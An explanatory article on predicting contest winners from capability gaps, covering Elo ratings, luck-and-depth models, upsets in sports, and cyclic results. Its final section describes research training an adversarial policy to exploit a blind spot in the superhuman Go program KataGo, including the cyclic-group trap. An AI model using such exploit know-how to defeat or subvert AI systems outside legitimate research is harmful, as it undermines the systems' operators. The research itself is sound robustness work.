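# Capability gaps and upsets: when a large advantage predicts the winner

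## Predicting who wins from a difference in capability

A capability-based forecast predicts the winner of a contest mainly from how much more capable one side is than the other. Chess federations build such forecasts into their rating systems, and bookmakers and tournament organisers use the same family of statistical models to set odds and draw up brackets (Harvard Gazette, 2026). People reason about wars between large and small states in much the same way, but with less calculation.

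An ordinary club player can't foresee the moves of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, because anyone who could would play as well as the program does. Yet everyone knows that Stockfish will win. This is puzzling because the result depends entirely on the moves. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses the example in an argument about AI, but the same puzzle applies to other forecasts based on a difference in capability.

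### Capability, gaps and upsets

Capability is how well an agent tends to achieve its aims in a given kind of contest, as measured before the contest. A capability gap is the difference in capability between two sides on a stated scale, such as chess rating points. The underdog is the side with the lower measured capability, and an upset is a win by the underdog. A beginner's draw against a master does not count as an upset here.

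The forecast would be empty without the words "measured before". Someone who decides after a contest that the winner must have been the more capable side, because it won, will never meet an upset and has predicted nothing. A chess performance rating is also calculated after the event. It is the rating at which a player's results in a set of games would have been expected. In the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, a score of 76 per cent corresponds to a gap of 202 points, so a player who scores 76 per cent against opponents averaging 1800 has a performance rating of about 2002. That is a fair summary of the tournament but does not explain the result, since "she scored 76 per cent because she was playing at 2002 strength" repeats the score in other units. *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection*, a set of lecture slides from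 the University at Buffalo, distinguishes assessment of how well people did from prediction of how well they will do. A rating built from last year's games counts as a forecast of tomorrow's because it can turn out wrong.

### From a rating gap to an expected score

The Elo rating is a number for playing strength. It takes its name from Arpad Elo, who described the system in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978). The absolute numbers are arbitrary and only differences matter. If the favourite's rating exceeds the underdog's by d points, then for the favourite

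expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The 400 in the formula comes from a convention, explained in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, that a lead of 400 rating points should mean odds of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of d points means odds of 10^(d/400) to 1. Converting those odds into an expected share of the game points gives the formula, 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). The expected share is about 0.76 for a lead of 200 rating points, 0.91 for 400 and 0.99 for 800. FIDE uses a printed table for its calculations, and an older edition of its handbook described the formula as a close approximation to that table.

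| Rating gap | Odds for the favourite | Expected score by the formula | Expected score in the official table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Expected score counts a win as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing, so it can differ from the probability of winning. A player with an expected score of 0.76 might win 76 games in a hundred and lose 24, or might win 52, draw 48 and never lose, and the formula cannot distinguish the two cases. The underdog's expected score is therefore only an upper limit on the chance of an upset. At a gap of 400 points, the underdog is expected to score about 9 points in a hundred games, which could mean nine wins or eighteen draws and no wins. Mark Glickman, a statistician who once chaired the ratings committee of the U.S. Chess Federation, has been working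 on this defect. The Harvard Gazette notes that most existing systems do not model the chance of a draw, although a draw is the most common result among top players.

Ratings are based on past games and change after each new one. FIDE calculates the change by subtracting the player's expected score from the actual score and multiplying the difference by a factor called K, which is 20 for most established players below 2400. An underdog rated 200 points lower has an expected score of 0.24, so with K at 20 a win adds 15.2 points and a loss subtracts 4.8. A player whose rating is too low will keep scoring more than expected, and the rating will rise until the predictions are right on average.

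The system can predict the winner between two players who have never met because, as Moreland and Superdock (2018) point out in *Predicting outcomes for games of skill*, it draws on every game each side has played, against anyone. They tested it on a simulated league of nine teams, whose points they drew at random around fixed averages ranging from 11 to 27. After five million matches, the win rates that the ratings predicted against an average opponent matched the true ones almost perfectly. This was an easy case, because no team improved or declined and no team had a style that troubled one opponent more than another. The test confirms that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold, but gives little evidence of how often they hold.

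Real chess results fit the formula less well. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, recalls his earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014, in which results did not follow FIDE's table. FIDE compressed the entire rating scale in March 2024 to bring results and the table back into line. The misfit is easiest to see where the gap is very large. Jeff Sonas, a chess statistician quoted in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025), examined the 199 games between January 2022 and April 2023 in which players rated between 2600 and 2799 met opponents below 2000. The stronger players scored 192 points, dropping seven where the official table predicts a loss of between zero and four. The formula associates their 96.5 per cent score with a gap of about 575 points, yet every gap in the sample was above 600. Some of the shortfall may come from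 weaker players whose ratings were too low, since the games predate the compression.

FIDE adjusts this part of the curve with the rule in the title of Friedel's article. For most players, it counts any gap above 400 points as 400 when it updates ratings, which caps the favourite's expected score at 0.92. In October 2025 FIDE removed the cap for players rated 2650 and above. A grandmaster rated 2650 now gains nothing for beating an opponent rated 1900 and loses five points for a draw, because the rating table treats the win as certain. Sonas suggests that a cap at 500 or 600 points, with expected scores of 0.96 or 0.98, might have matched real results better.

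*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the program's rating at 3700. The human record is 2882, set by Magnus Carlsen, so Stockfish would be roughly a hundred-to-one favourite against him at his peak. (The figure is rough because engines mostly earn their ratings against other engines.) A club player rated 1700 would be 2000 points behind Stockfish, and the formula gives that player an expected score of about one point in 100,000 games. But Elo also worked with the normal distribution, or bell curve, and a normal curve that reproduces FIDE's table gives less than one point in a trillion games. Moreland and Superdock call the difference between the two curves negligible for their purposes, and at gaps of a few hundred points it is. At 2000 points the curves differ by a factor of more than ten million, and nobody has played the games that would show which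 is closer. Under FIDE's regulations, a perfect score leaves the gap "necessarily indeterminate", and the table lists it as a nominal 800. The club player is right to expect a loss on either curve, but the exact odds are an extrapolation.

Some people object to reducing skill to one number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, mocks this objection in a parable, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025). Mr. Humman, a middling club chess player, considers himself the equal of the local champion because he knows one opening very well, while the champion is only an all-rounder. In a passage that apriiori (2025) reproduces in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, a character called Tessa concedes that the truth is more complicated than one big difference in Elo. She replies that there are many small differences in skill, most of which favor the same player,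 and that the rating averages them across the positions likely to arise when the two men play. This seems right, and it answers Mr. Humman's claim. But the average covers the positions that ordinary play produces, so it would not describe the skill gap in a game that an opponent had managed to steer elsewhere.

### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Ratings show that people can forecast results without foreseeing moves, but not why. The usual starting point for explaining this is Vinge's principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An editor once turned down his proposed story about a human with amplified intelligence because neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a former online reference work with much material on AI alignment, states that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent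 one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. You cannot play that well, so you cannot predict every move.

One reader objects on the same page that a patient person could work out each of Deep Blue's moves by following its program with pencil and paper. This is true, so the principle should cover only predictions that come from the person's own judgement, in roughly the time available for the game. Following the program by hand would take years per move, so the objection does little to weaken this narrower principle.

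The principle leaves out that confidence about the result rises while confidence about the moves falls, which Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names after the same author. Yudkowsky had worked through this in two essays of October 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence* he imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is a weak player, and if someone asked him to guess either man's next move, he would look for the best move he could find and give the same answer for both. He concludes that his belief that Kasparov is the better player is about where the game ends. He puts more probability on the class of final positions in which Kasparov has won than on the classes in which the game is drawn or Mr. G has won. That belief can be false, and the result of a single game is evidence for or against it.

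His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict which way the car will turn at each junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town and took entirely different turns. Most predictions start from the present state and work forward, but the passenger can make this one without knowing the starting point.

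Several readers found this less remarkable than he did. In the discussion of a later reposting of the essay, one observed that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, yet everyone knows that a long run of tosses will come out close to half heads, and the coin is not intelligent. Another reader, commenting on *Belief in Intelligence*, gave the example of a pinball, which bounces unpredictably and ends in the hole at the bottom. A further reader in that thread gave a good answer, which was that the probabilities of the single steps are enough to work out the final result for the coin or the pinball, but not for Kasparov. One could write down a probability for each of his moves and still not know who was going to win, unless one also knew that he was trying to win.

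### The same odds on every move, and opposite results

The companion essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*, turns that answer into a thought experiment. For any chess position, Yudkowsky estimates how likely Kasparov would be to make each legal move. His estimates are vague but not worthless, since he can at least rule out most of the suicidal moves. A computer opponent then picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Yudkowsky's predictions for this opponent are the same on every turn as his predictions for Kasparov, yet he would easily beat the random opponent and lose badly to Kasparov.

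A person can give well-calibrated odds on every move an opponent might make in chess and learn nothing from them about the opponent's strength. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events he gives a ten per cent chance happen about one time in ten. Anyone can achieve this in chess by spreading the probability evenly. If there are 37 legal moves, he can give each a probability of 1/37, and exactly one of them will occur.

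The engine's choice depends on facts about the position that the player has failed to work out, while the random opponent's choice depends only on the player's own guesses. Suppose that the club player sees a possible queen sacrifice and thinks it almost certainly a blunder, with a 2 per cent chance of being the best move. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the engine always finds the best move. The player should then expect the engine to sacrifice the queen with a probability of 2 per cent. The random opponent will also do so with a probability of 2 per cent, because it picks its moves using the player's probabilities. If the engine makes the sacrifice, the player learns that it was the best move and that the position is worse than it looked. If the random opponent makes it, the chance that it was the best move is still 2 per cent, and the player can take the queen with little worry.

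The difference accumulates over a whole game. Suppose that in each position the player's list puts 10 per cent of its probability on moves that are serious mistakes, though the player cannot tell which they are. The random opponent then has about a 1.5 per cent chance of playing 40 moves without a serious mistake (0.9^40). A strong engine may well make none, even though the player assigned the same odds to its moves.

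A player who could trace all the consequences of the rules would never be in this position, because they would know which moves were mistakes and assign zero probability to the engine making them. People are not, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "logically omniscient". The rules of chess fit on a page and in a sense settle the outcome of every possible line of play, but no human mind can follow them that far. Stockfish cannot either, as *If Anyone Builds It* points out, though it follows them further than people do. So the club player's odds on the moves don't capture everything the player believes about the game. The player also believes that the opponent chooses moves because they win, and the prediction of the result rests mostly on that belief.

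The random opponent is weak only because it chooses moves using the estimates of Yudkowsky, who is a weak player himself. A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* proposed using Kasparov's own estimates of what he would play instead, and expected the result to easily beat any amateur. This is probably correct, since his estimates would put very little probability on bad moves.

### What the forecast takes for granted

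The passenger on the way to the airport does not know the route, but according to Yudkowsky he has to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a journey, and knows the city well enough. In chess, most of the equivalent conditions hold without anyone noticing, which is one reason why the example is so persuasive and why one should be careful in applying it elsewhere.

To predict the winner from a difference in capability, an observer has to know what the stronger side is trying to do. In a tournament game, it is almost certainly trying to win. But if a father lets his small daughter win a game, a forecast based on his rating will be wrong even though he is as skilled as ever.

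Greater capability also predicts success only when the aim is achievable. *What is Vinge's principle?*, an explainer, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which ordinary people can learn to play perfectly. Even the most intelligent machine imaginable will only draw against an opponent who knows the right replies, because there are no better moves to find. A particular situation can also make success impossible, even when skill usually matters. Kasparov cannot save a chess position in which every legal move allows checkmate, and the best driver in the city cannot catch a plane that has left.

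Finally, predicting a win requires evidence of skill, and finding an agent's actions baffling is not enough. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that an agent may constantly surprise people by exploring possibilities they find hard to think about, yet be less competent than they are overall. The random chess opponent is surprising too, but it doesn't have Kasparov's record. One sceptical reader of *Belief in Intelligence* made the comparison with a room thermostat. Nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but anyone can say what the temperature will be. We know that something is controlling the temperature because the result stays the same while the actions vary. Likewise, we know that Kasparov can beat ordinary masters because he has done it repeatedly, against different people and by different means.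 The reader thought that this removed the mystery, and it largely does. It also means that the forecast is only as good as the record behind it, and that a record from one kind of contest may be a poor guide to another.

An Elo rating summarizes a record of this sort in one number, for a game in which the aim is known and the starting position gives both sides a real chance. Outside chess, a forecaster has to establish these things case by case. How fast certainty grows as the gap widens is also an open question, since the curve that fits chess may not fit football or war. Another question is what can still make the forecast wrong when the gap is real and has been measured properly.

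## Luck, the depth of a game and the chance of an upset

The Elo curve rises at a fixed rate and has no floor, so the underdog's expected score keeps shrinking towards zero as the gap grows. Both features are assumptions, and they may suit some contests better than others. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, turned them into quantities that one can estimate from a record of wins and losses. In their model, the stronger side's probability of winning is

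P(win) = alpha/2 + (1 − alpha) / (1 + e^(−beta × gap))

With alpha at zero, this is the same kind of curve as Elo's on a different scale.

Alpha is the luck parameter, the share of contests that chance decides however large the gap. In effect, the players toss a coin for the result with probability alpha, and otherwise they play a game of skill that follows the usual curve. The underdog wins half of the coin tosses, so its chance of winning can never fall below alpha/2. If alpha is 0.1, a hopeless player beats a perfect one in 5 per cent of contests. Roulette has an alpha of 1, chess may have an alpha of 0, and poker and backgammon are in between.

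Alpha measures luck in a narrower sense than the everyday one. It covers only the upsets that would still happen if the capability gap were infinite. Someone who beats a slightly better opponent has often been lucky in the ordinary sense, but the standard curve already allows for that.

Beta sets how steeply the curve rises. It measures the depth of competition, the number of distinguishable levels of skill. Jerdee and Newman define one level as the difference in skill at which the better player wins 73 per cent of the time, leaving alpha aside. They scale the gap so that a typical pair of competitors is one unit apart, which makes beta the number of levels between that pair. On the Elo scale a level is about 174 points, so a club player rated 1700 is between eleven and twelve levels below Stockfish. William Robertie, a world backgammon champion, proposed a similar count in 1980, but he measured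 from the worst player to the best. Jerdee and Newman prefer the typical pair because the range from worst to best tends to grow as more players join the sample.

### Estimates for games, sports and animals

Jerdee and Newman fitted the model to 15 sets of results, and the table shows ten of them. The last column shows how often the stronger of a typical pair should win, calculated by applying the formula to Jerdee and Newman's average estimates.

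| Contest | Depth (beta) | Luck (alpha) | Stronger side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrabble tournaments | 0.68 | 0.09 | 65% |
| NBA basketball | 1.01 | 0.13 | 70% |
| Online chess | 1.17 | 0.07 | 74% |
| Men's professional tennis | 1.44 | 0.04 | 80% |
| Men's international football | 1.73 | 0.04 | 84% |
| Hiring between computer science departments | 4.25 | 0.01 | 98% |
| Dogs | 8.74 | 0.11 | 94% |
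| Baboons | 13.19 | 0.02 | 99% |
| Mice | 26.48 | 0.25 | 88% |
| Hyenas | 100.58 | 0.02 | 99% |

(A department "wins" when another department hires one of its doctoral graduates. The animal figures come from aggressive or dominance encounters within a single group.)

Chess is much shallower than contests among captive mice, probably because beta depends on who meets whom as well as on the game. Chess players look for opponents near their own level, and leagues keep out teams that would always lose, because a foregone result is dull to play and to watch. Captive animals can't choose their opponents this way. Chess has many levels between a beginner and a grandmaster, but a typical pair in this sample of online players was only about one level apart.

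The luck estimates for games and sports are less certain than they look in the table. In general, the data could not rule out an alpha of zero. When most contests are close, high luck and low depth have almost the same effect, since each brings the stronger side's chance of winning closer to one half. Their effects differ clearly only in lopsided contests, which are rare in sport. Jerdee and Newman tested the model by predicting a hidden fifth of each set of results from the rest. The full model did at least as well as every alternative they tried, but in games and sports a version without luck was often about as good.

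The mouse data include lopsided contests and show strong evidence of luck. An alpha of 0.25 means that the lowest-ranking mouse should win about one in eight encounters with the highest-ranking. When Jerdee and Newman set alpha to zero, the estimated depth for the mice fell from 26 to 2.1, close to the figures for sport. A forecaster who ignored luck would have mistaken a steep hierarchy with frequent upsets for a shallow one.

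Asztalos, Balázs and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchy and ranking in pairwise sports contests*, applied the same formula to about 350,000 tennis matches and 320,000 fencing bouts at elite level. They fitted alpha and beta to each year's results, then predicted the next year's. When they measured strength by Elo ratings, the predicted winner lost about 34 per cent of the tennis matches. In men's sabre, the predicted winner lost 30 per cent of bouts with Elo ratings and 27 per cent with the fencing federation's official ranking. So the frequency of upsets depends partly on how well the gap is measured, because in some apparent upsets the better fencer won and the rating was wrong.

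Asztalos and colleagues also compared the two phases of a sabre tournament, the opening pools, in which every fencer in a small group meets every other, and the knock-out that follows. They inferred that upsets are more common in the knock-out. This is surprising, because a knock-out bout goes to 15 touches and a pool bout to only five, and a longer bout ought to favour the better fencer. The evidence is indirect, though, because they counted circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and compared the count with the number expected from the ratings.

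### How often underdogs win in team sports

In *Parity and Predictability of Competitions*, Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner counted upsets in more than 300,000 league games, some from the nineteenth century. They reconstructed the league table for each date and recorded an upset whenever the team with the worse record won. They counted a draw as half an upset, though leaving draws out changed the upset frequencies by at most two percentage points. A team with 49 wins and 50 losses is hardly an underdog against one with 50 wins and 49 losses, but excluding games between teams with such close records changed the frequencies by less than half a percentage point on average.

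Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win*, used a better measure of strength for four North American leagues. They took the betting odds on about 55,000 games between 2006 and 2016, checked that teams won about as often as the odds implied, and used the odds to estimate each team's weekly strength. An average team has a strength of zero, and a team with a strength of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of beating it on neutral ground, so one unit of strength equals one level in the luck and depth model. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of these strengths.

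| League | Upset frequency | Spread of team strength |
|---|---|---|
| English top-division football | 45.2% | – |
| Major League Baseball | 44.1% | 0.18 |
| National Hockey League | 41.4% | 0.25 |
| National Basketball Association | 36.5% | 0.66 |
| National Football League | 36.4% | 0.56 |

The upset frequencies in baseball and English football come close to the 50 per cent that pure chance would give. A baseball team stronger than 97.5 per cent of the others has only a 58 per cent chance of beating an average opponent, while a basketball team of the same standing has a 77 per cent chance. The spread between basketball teams agrees fairly well with the luck and depth model. On these figures, two NBA teams picked at random typically differ by about 0.93 of a level, and Jerdee and Newman estimated 1.01 from different seasons by a different method.

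Upsets could be common in baseball either because chance decides many games or because the teams are almost equal. Betting odds alone can't show which explanation is right. If gusts of wind began to decide more games, the odds would move towards even and the teams would look closer in strength, even though their skill hadn't changed.

Frequent upsets can result from luck or from evenly matched competitors, and adding a very weak competitor would help show which. Underdogs would win nearly half of the games that produce a winner both in a coin-tossing league and in a chess league of grandmasters with almost equal ratings. If a beginner replaced one member of each league, the beginner would still win half of the coin tosses but lose practically every game of chess. Professional baseball surely resembles the chess league, since no one expects a school team to win 44 per cent of its games against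 professionals.

NFL history also suggests that gaps in ability matter a great deal. The league's games became much less predictable over 40 years, which Ben-Naim and colleagues attribute to revenue sharing, the draft of new players and harder schedules for strong teams. Sharing money and players makes teams more equal without adding luck to the game. A league's upset frequency therefore describes games between teams good enough to belong to that league, and is a poor guide to games between teams much further apart in ability.

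### Repeated contests and single ones

A modest edge becomes more reliable when the two sides meet many times. Suppose that the favourite has a 60 per cent chance in each game of a best-of-seven series. It must win four games before it loses four, and it can lose none, one, two or three along the way, in 1, 4, 10 or 20 possible orders. Its chance of winning the series is

0.6^4 × (1 + 4 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.4³) = 0.71

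A side that wins 60 per cent of its games would have about an 85 per cent chance of winning a best-of-25 and a 98 per cent chance of winning a best-of-101. The favourite's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of games, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. A small edge therefore needs a long series to decide the winner reliably. For a 95 per cent chance of winning, the same side needs a series of about 65 games, and a side that wins 55 per cent of its games needs about 270.

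Real seasons are often too short for the best team to finish first reliably. *Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) simulated the four North American leagues with their actual season lengths and a fixed upset probability for each. The best team finished with the best record in 45 per cent of basketball seasons and in 30 to 32 per cent of seasons in the other three leagues. The true figures for a dominant team are probably higher, because a fixed probability crudely assumes that the best team has no larger edge over the worst team than over the second best. In the luck and depth model, this is the extreme case where beta is infinite and alpha alone determines the upset probability.

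Knock-out tournaments protect the best team from upsets even less. If there are 16 teams and the weaker team wins each game with probability 0.4, the best team wins the four games it needs 13 per cent of the time (0.6^4), and the weakest team does so 2.6 per cent of the time (0.4^4). In a league, the weakest team's chance of winning shrinks exponentially as the number of teams grows.

Playing a series also lowers the minimum chance of winning that the luck parameter gives the underdog. If alpha is 0.1, the underdog has at least a 5 per cent chance in a single contest, however large the gap. In a best-of-seven, that minimum falls to about one in 5,000, because the underdog has to be lucky four times. The New England Patriots of 2007, the strongest NFL team that Lopez and colleagues found, had an 87 per cent chance of beating an average opponent at their peak. They won all 16 games of the regular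 season and then lost the Super Bowl, which is a single game.

The definition of a single contest needs care, because many contests are made up of repeated smaller ones. A tennis player who wins 55 per cent of points will win about 62 per cent of games, if we ignore the advantage of serving. Winning a set takes at least six games, so the player's advantage grows again. A football match may be decided by one or two goals, so the better side's advantage has much less chance to add up.

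Playing more games averages out only the luck that varies from one game to the next. Suppose the better of two players always wins, but a forecaster is unsure which one is better and gives his favourite a 60 per cent chance of winning a single game. A best-of-seven match between them will end 4–0, but before it starts he should still give his favourite only a 60 per cent chance of winning it.

### Why underdogs gain from riskier play

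A side that expects to lose can improve its chance of winning by making the result less predictable. Suppose a basketball team expects to lose by 10 points on average, and the margin follows a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 10. The team wins if it does more than one standard deviation better than expected, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. If it switches to a plan with more long-range shots that keeps the average the same but raises the standard deviation to 15, it needs to do only two-thirds of a standard deviation better than expected, and its chance of winning rises to 25 per cent. Its heaviest losses will be larger, but losing by 30 points is no worse than losing by 10 if only winning matters.

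The plan can improve the team's chance of winning even if it makes the average result worse. If the team does two points worse on average, its chance of winning is 21 per cent, and the benefit disappears only when it does five points worse. A shorter game also helps the underdog, since it gives the better side fewer chances to use its advantage.

There are limits to how much an underdog can gain by taking risks. In chess, a wild position makes mistakes more likely on both sides, but the stronger player usually makes fewer of them, so the underdog may lose more from the complications than it gains from the uncertainty. The most useful gambles are those whose outcome depends little on skill. No ordinary gamble is enough for a side that is very far behind. If the basketball team were expected to lose by 60 points, the riskier plan would raise its chance of winning from about one in a billion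 to about three in 100,000, which would still leave it with no realistic hope.

### Skill ceilings and draws

In some games, extra skill soon stops mattering. Tic-tac-toe has only a few levels of skill, and anyone can learn to force a draw. Two players at the top level may differ greatly in general ability, but their capability gap in this game is zero, so they always draw. Luck has a different effect, because under a high alpha the stronger player sometimes loses.

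Chess may also have a ceiling, far above human play. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, even a perfect program could not force a win against an opponent who made no serious mistake. Human players do make serious mistakes, so a club player would still almost certainly lose to Stockfish. Between two very strong programs, however, further improvement may bring more draws and few extra wins.

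Even below the level of perfect play, a weaker chess player can aim for a draw. Exchanging pieces and simplifying the position leaves fewer difficult decisions to get wrong. Whether to play this way or take risks depends on which result the player needs. Over a hundred games, cautious play might bring 48 draws and reckless play 24 wins, which count equally in the rating formula. Caution is the better choice when a draw is enough to win a prize, but a player who must win has to be reckless.

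Jerdee and Newman removed all ties from their data, which excluded between 10 and 30 per cent of the chess and football games. Their estimates for chess therefore leave out draws, which a much weaker player can more realistically hope for than a win.

### Whether the Elo curve holds at very large gaps

A small amount of luck barely changes the underdog's chance of winning when the players are well matched, but it accounts for nearly all of that chance when the gap is very large. The table compares the underdog's chance under the Elo formula with its chance when alpha is 0.01, ignoring draws.

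| Rating gap | Underdog's chance, no luck | Underdog's chance, alpha = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24.0% | 24.3% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 800 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Telling the two curves apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 20,000 games at a gap of 400 points. At 2000 points, a thousand games would be plenty, because one curve predicts about five upsets and the other almost none. An alpha of 0.01 is plausible for people, who fall ill, lose on time or overlook a simple threat.

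Serious games across such gaps are rare, and chess officials have reasons to discourage them. Under FIDE's 400-point rule, a top grandmaster gained 0.8 points for beating anyone rated far below him. Friedel notes that players call collecting such points "farming". *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* reports that the rule applied to every game until the end of 2021. From January 2022 a player could benefit from it only once per tournament, and FIDE lifted that restriction in March 2024. FIDE estimates that the October 2025 exemption for top players affects about 70 grandmasters. Under FIDE's *Change in Rapid & Blitz Rating Regulations* (2024), rapid and blitz games across a gap of 600 points or more, which would best test the curve, do not count towards ratings if either player is rated above 2600.

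Hikaru Nakamura, then rated just above 2800, prompted the change of October 2025. According to *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025), he won all 11 of his games in two American state championships against players rated no higher than 2250. He wanted to play enough games to qualify for another tournament, but he also gained nine rating points. His perfect score is only weak evidence that the cap of 0.92 on his expected score was too low, because a player with a 92 per cent chance of winning each game would win 11 in a row about 40 per cent of the time.

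In the 199 games that Jeff Sonas collected with rating gaps of more than 600, the favourites dropped 3.5 per cent of the points, which is the smallest share they could drop if alpha were 0.07. Jerdee and Newman estimated the same alpha for online chess, but the match is probably a coincidence, since they excluded draws and Sonas's figure includes them. Larger samples could test whether luck caused the shortfall. If it did, favourites should still drop about 3.5 per cent of the points at gaps of 700, 900 and 1100. If some of the weaker players were underrated instead, the share should keep falling as the gap grows.

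There is good reason to suspect underrating. *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players* reports that the correction of March 2024 raised each rating below 2000 by 40 per cent of its distance from 2000. A player rated 1400 moved up to 1640, so the gap to a player rated 2000 shrank from 600 points to 360. By the Elo formula, the weaker player's expected score rose from 3 per cent to 11 per cent, although neither player's strength had changed. Large gaps are especially prone to such errors because the system rarely measures them directly. It infers them from chains of games between players of similar strength, and small errors at each link add up. Moreland and Superdock warn of a related problem in American football, where ratings for very large winning margins are unreliable because such margins are rare.

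Chess results are therefore not a good basis for choosing between one in 200 and one in 100,000 as the club player's chance against Stockfish.

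## How weaker players beat stronger ones by exploiting a specific weakness

Both estimates assume that only the distance between two players on a single scale matters. This assumption fails in some contests. A player who is far weaker by every general measure can still win nearly every game against a stronger opponent by using a method that works against that opponent and almost nobody else.

### Results that form cycles

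Intransitivity is a cycle of results in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This happens in rock-paper-scissors when one player always chooses rock, another always chooses paper and a third always chooses scissors. If they all play each other equally often, each wins half of their games and all three end up with the same rating. The Elo formula then predicts an even contest for every pair, although the result of every game is certain.

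"Beats" here means "wins more than half of the time". Single results can form a cycle by luck. If three equally good players each play one another once, this happens a quarter of the time. A genuine cycle persists however many games the players play.

Elo ratings can't represent a cycle in which A is favoured against B, B against C, and C against A, because rating gaps add up. If A is 200 points above B and B is 200 points above C, then A must be 400 points above C and should score 0.91 against C, so C can't be the favourite. Statisticians can represent cycles by giving each player extra numbers that describe style. But such a model needs data from games between the styles in question, so it can't predict the effect of a style that nobody has tried.

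### The spinning-top claim

Cycles may matter less among very strong players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, picture the possible strategies in a game as a spinning top. A strategy's height represents its general strength, and the width at that height represents the number of cycles among strategies of similar strength. The shape is wide in the middle and narrows to a point at the upper end, so cycles should become rarer as players approach perfect play.

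The wide middle exists because real games are long enough for players' moves to reveal something about how they play before the result is settled. One can therefore design a set of strategies in which each player identifies the opponent's strategy from the opening moves, then wins or loses according to any chosen pattern, including long cycles. This is impossible at the very tip, because a perfect player scores at least half the points over two games with colours swapped, whatever the opponent does.

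So the claim is certainly right about perfect play, but it is uncertain how close to perfection a player must come before cycles become rare. Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the shape in nine games, but they examined Go only on a 3×3 board rather than the usual 19×19. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found a similar shape in records of human chess games, and concluded that training a strong program for such games requires a large and varied population of strategies. The best Go programs instead learned mostly by playing against themselves.

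### An attacker trained against one program

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search through possible continuations then corrects both. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

An adversarial policy is a way of playing trained only to beat one opponent, not to play well in general. Adam Gleave and colleagues produced such policies in 2020 for a contest between simulated humanoid robots. Those robots performed below human level, so perhaps only mediocre agents were vulnerable. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) by training policies against KataGo, a superhuman Go program.

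Researchers froze a copy of KataGo so that it no longer learned, then trained a second network by having it play against the copy. This attacker began by playing at random. It could run any position through KataGo's network and use the output to help predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. A random player would lose every game against the full program and learn little, so the training began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

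The first attacker exploited a scoring rule by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, when the rules for computer Go gave the attacker more points. It won 99.9 per cent of its games after using only 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program.

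When the researchers repeated the training against the repaired KataGo, the new attacker found a serious weakness in how the program played Go. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The table shows the attacker's results against KataGo without the repair.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
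| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search clearly helps it against the attacker, but very slowly. Increasing the search about 2,400 times, to ten million visits, lowered the attacker's win rate from about 97 per cent to about 72 per cent. The second figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 58 and 84 per cent. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

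Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, including novices, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats them. No single Elo rating fits these results. A score of 97.3 per cent against KataGo would put the attacker about 620 points above KataGo, and therefore far above every human player, while its losses to amateurs would put it below them.

The attacker's wins over KataGo are upsets only if its capability is measured in games against other opponents. A forecaster who had watched a few dozen of its games against KataGo would rightly make it the favourite, because two players' record against each other, if long enough, is better evidence than their ratings.

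### The cyclic trap

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones eventually join into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills the remaining empty points next to it, capturing dozens of stones at once and winning the game.

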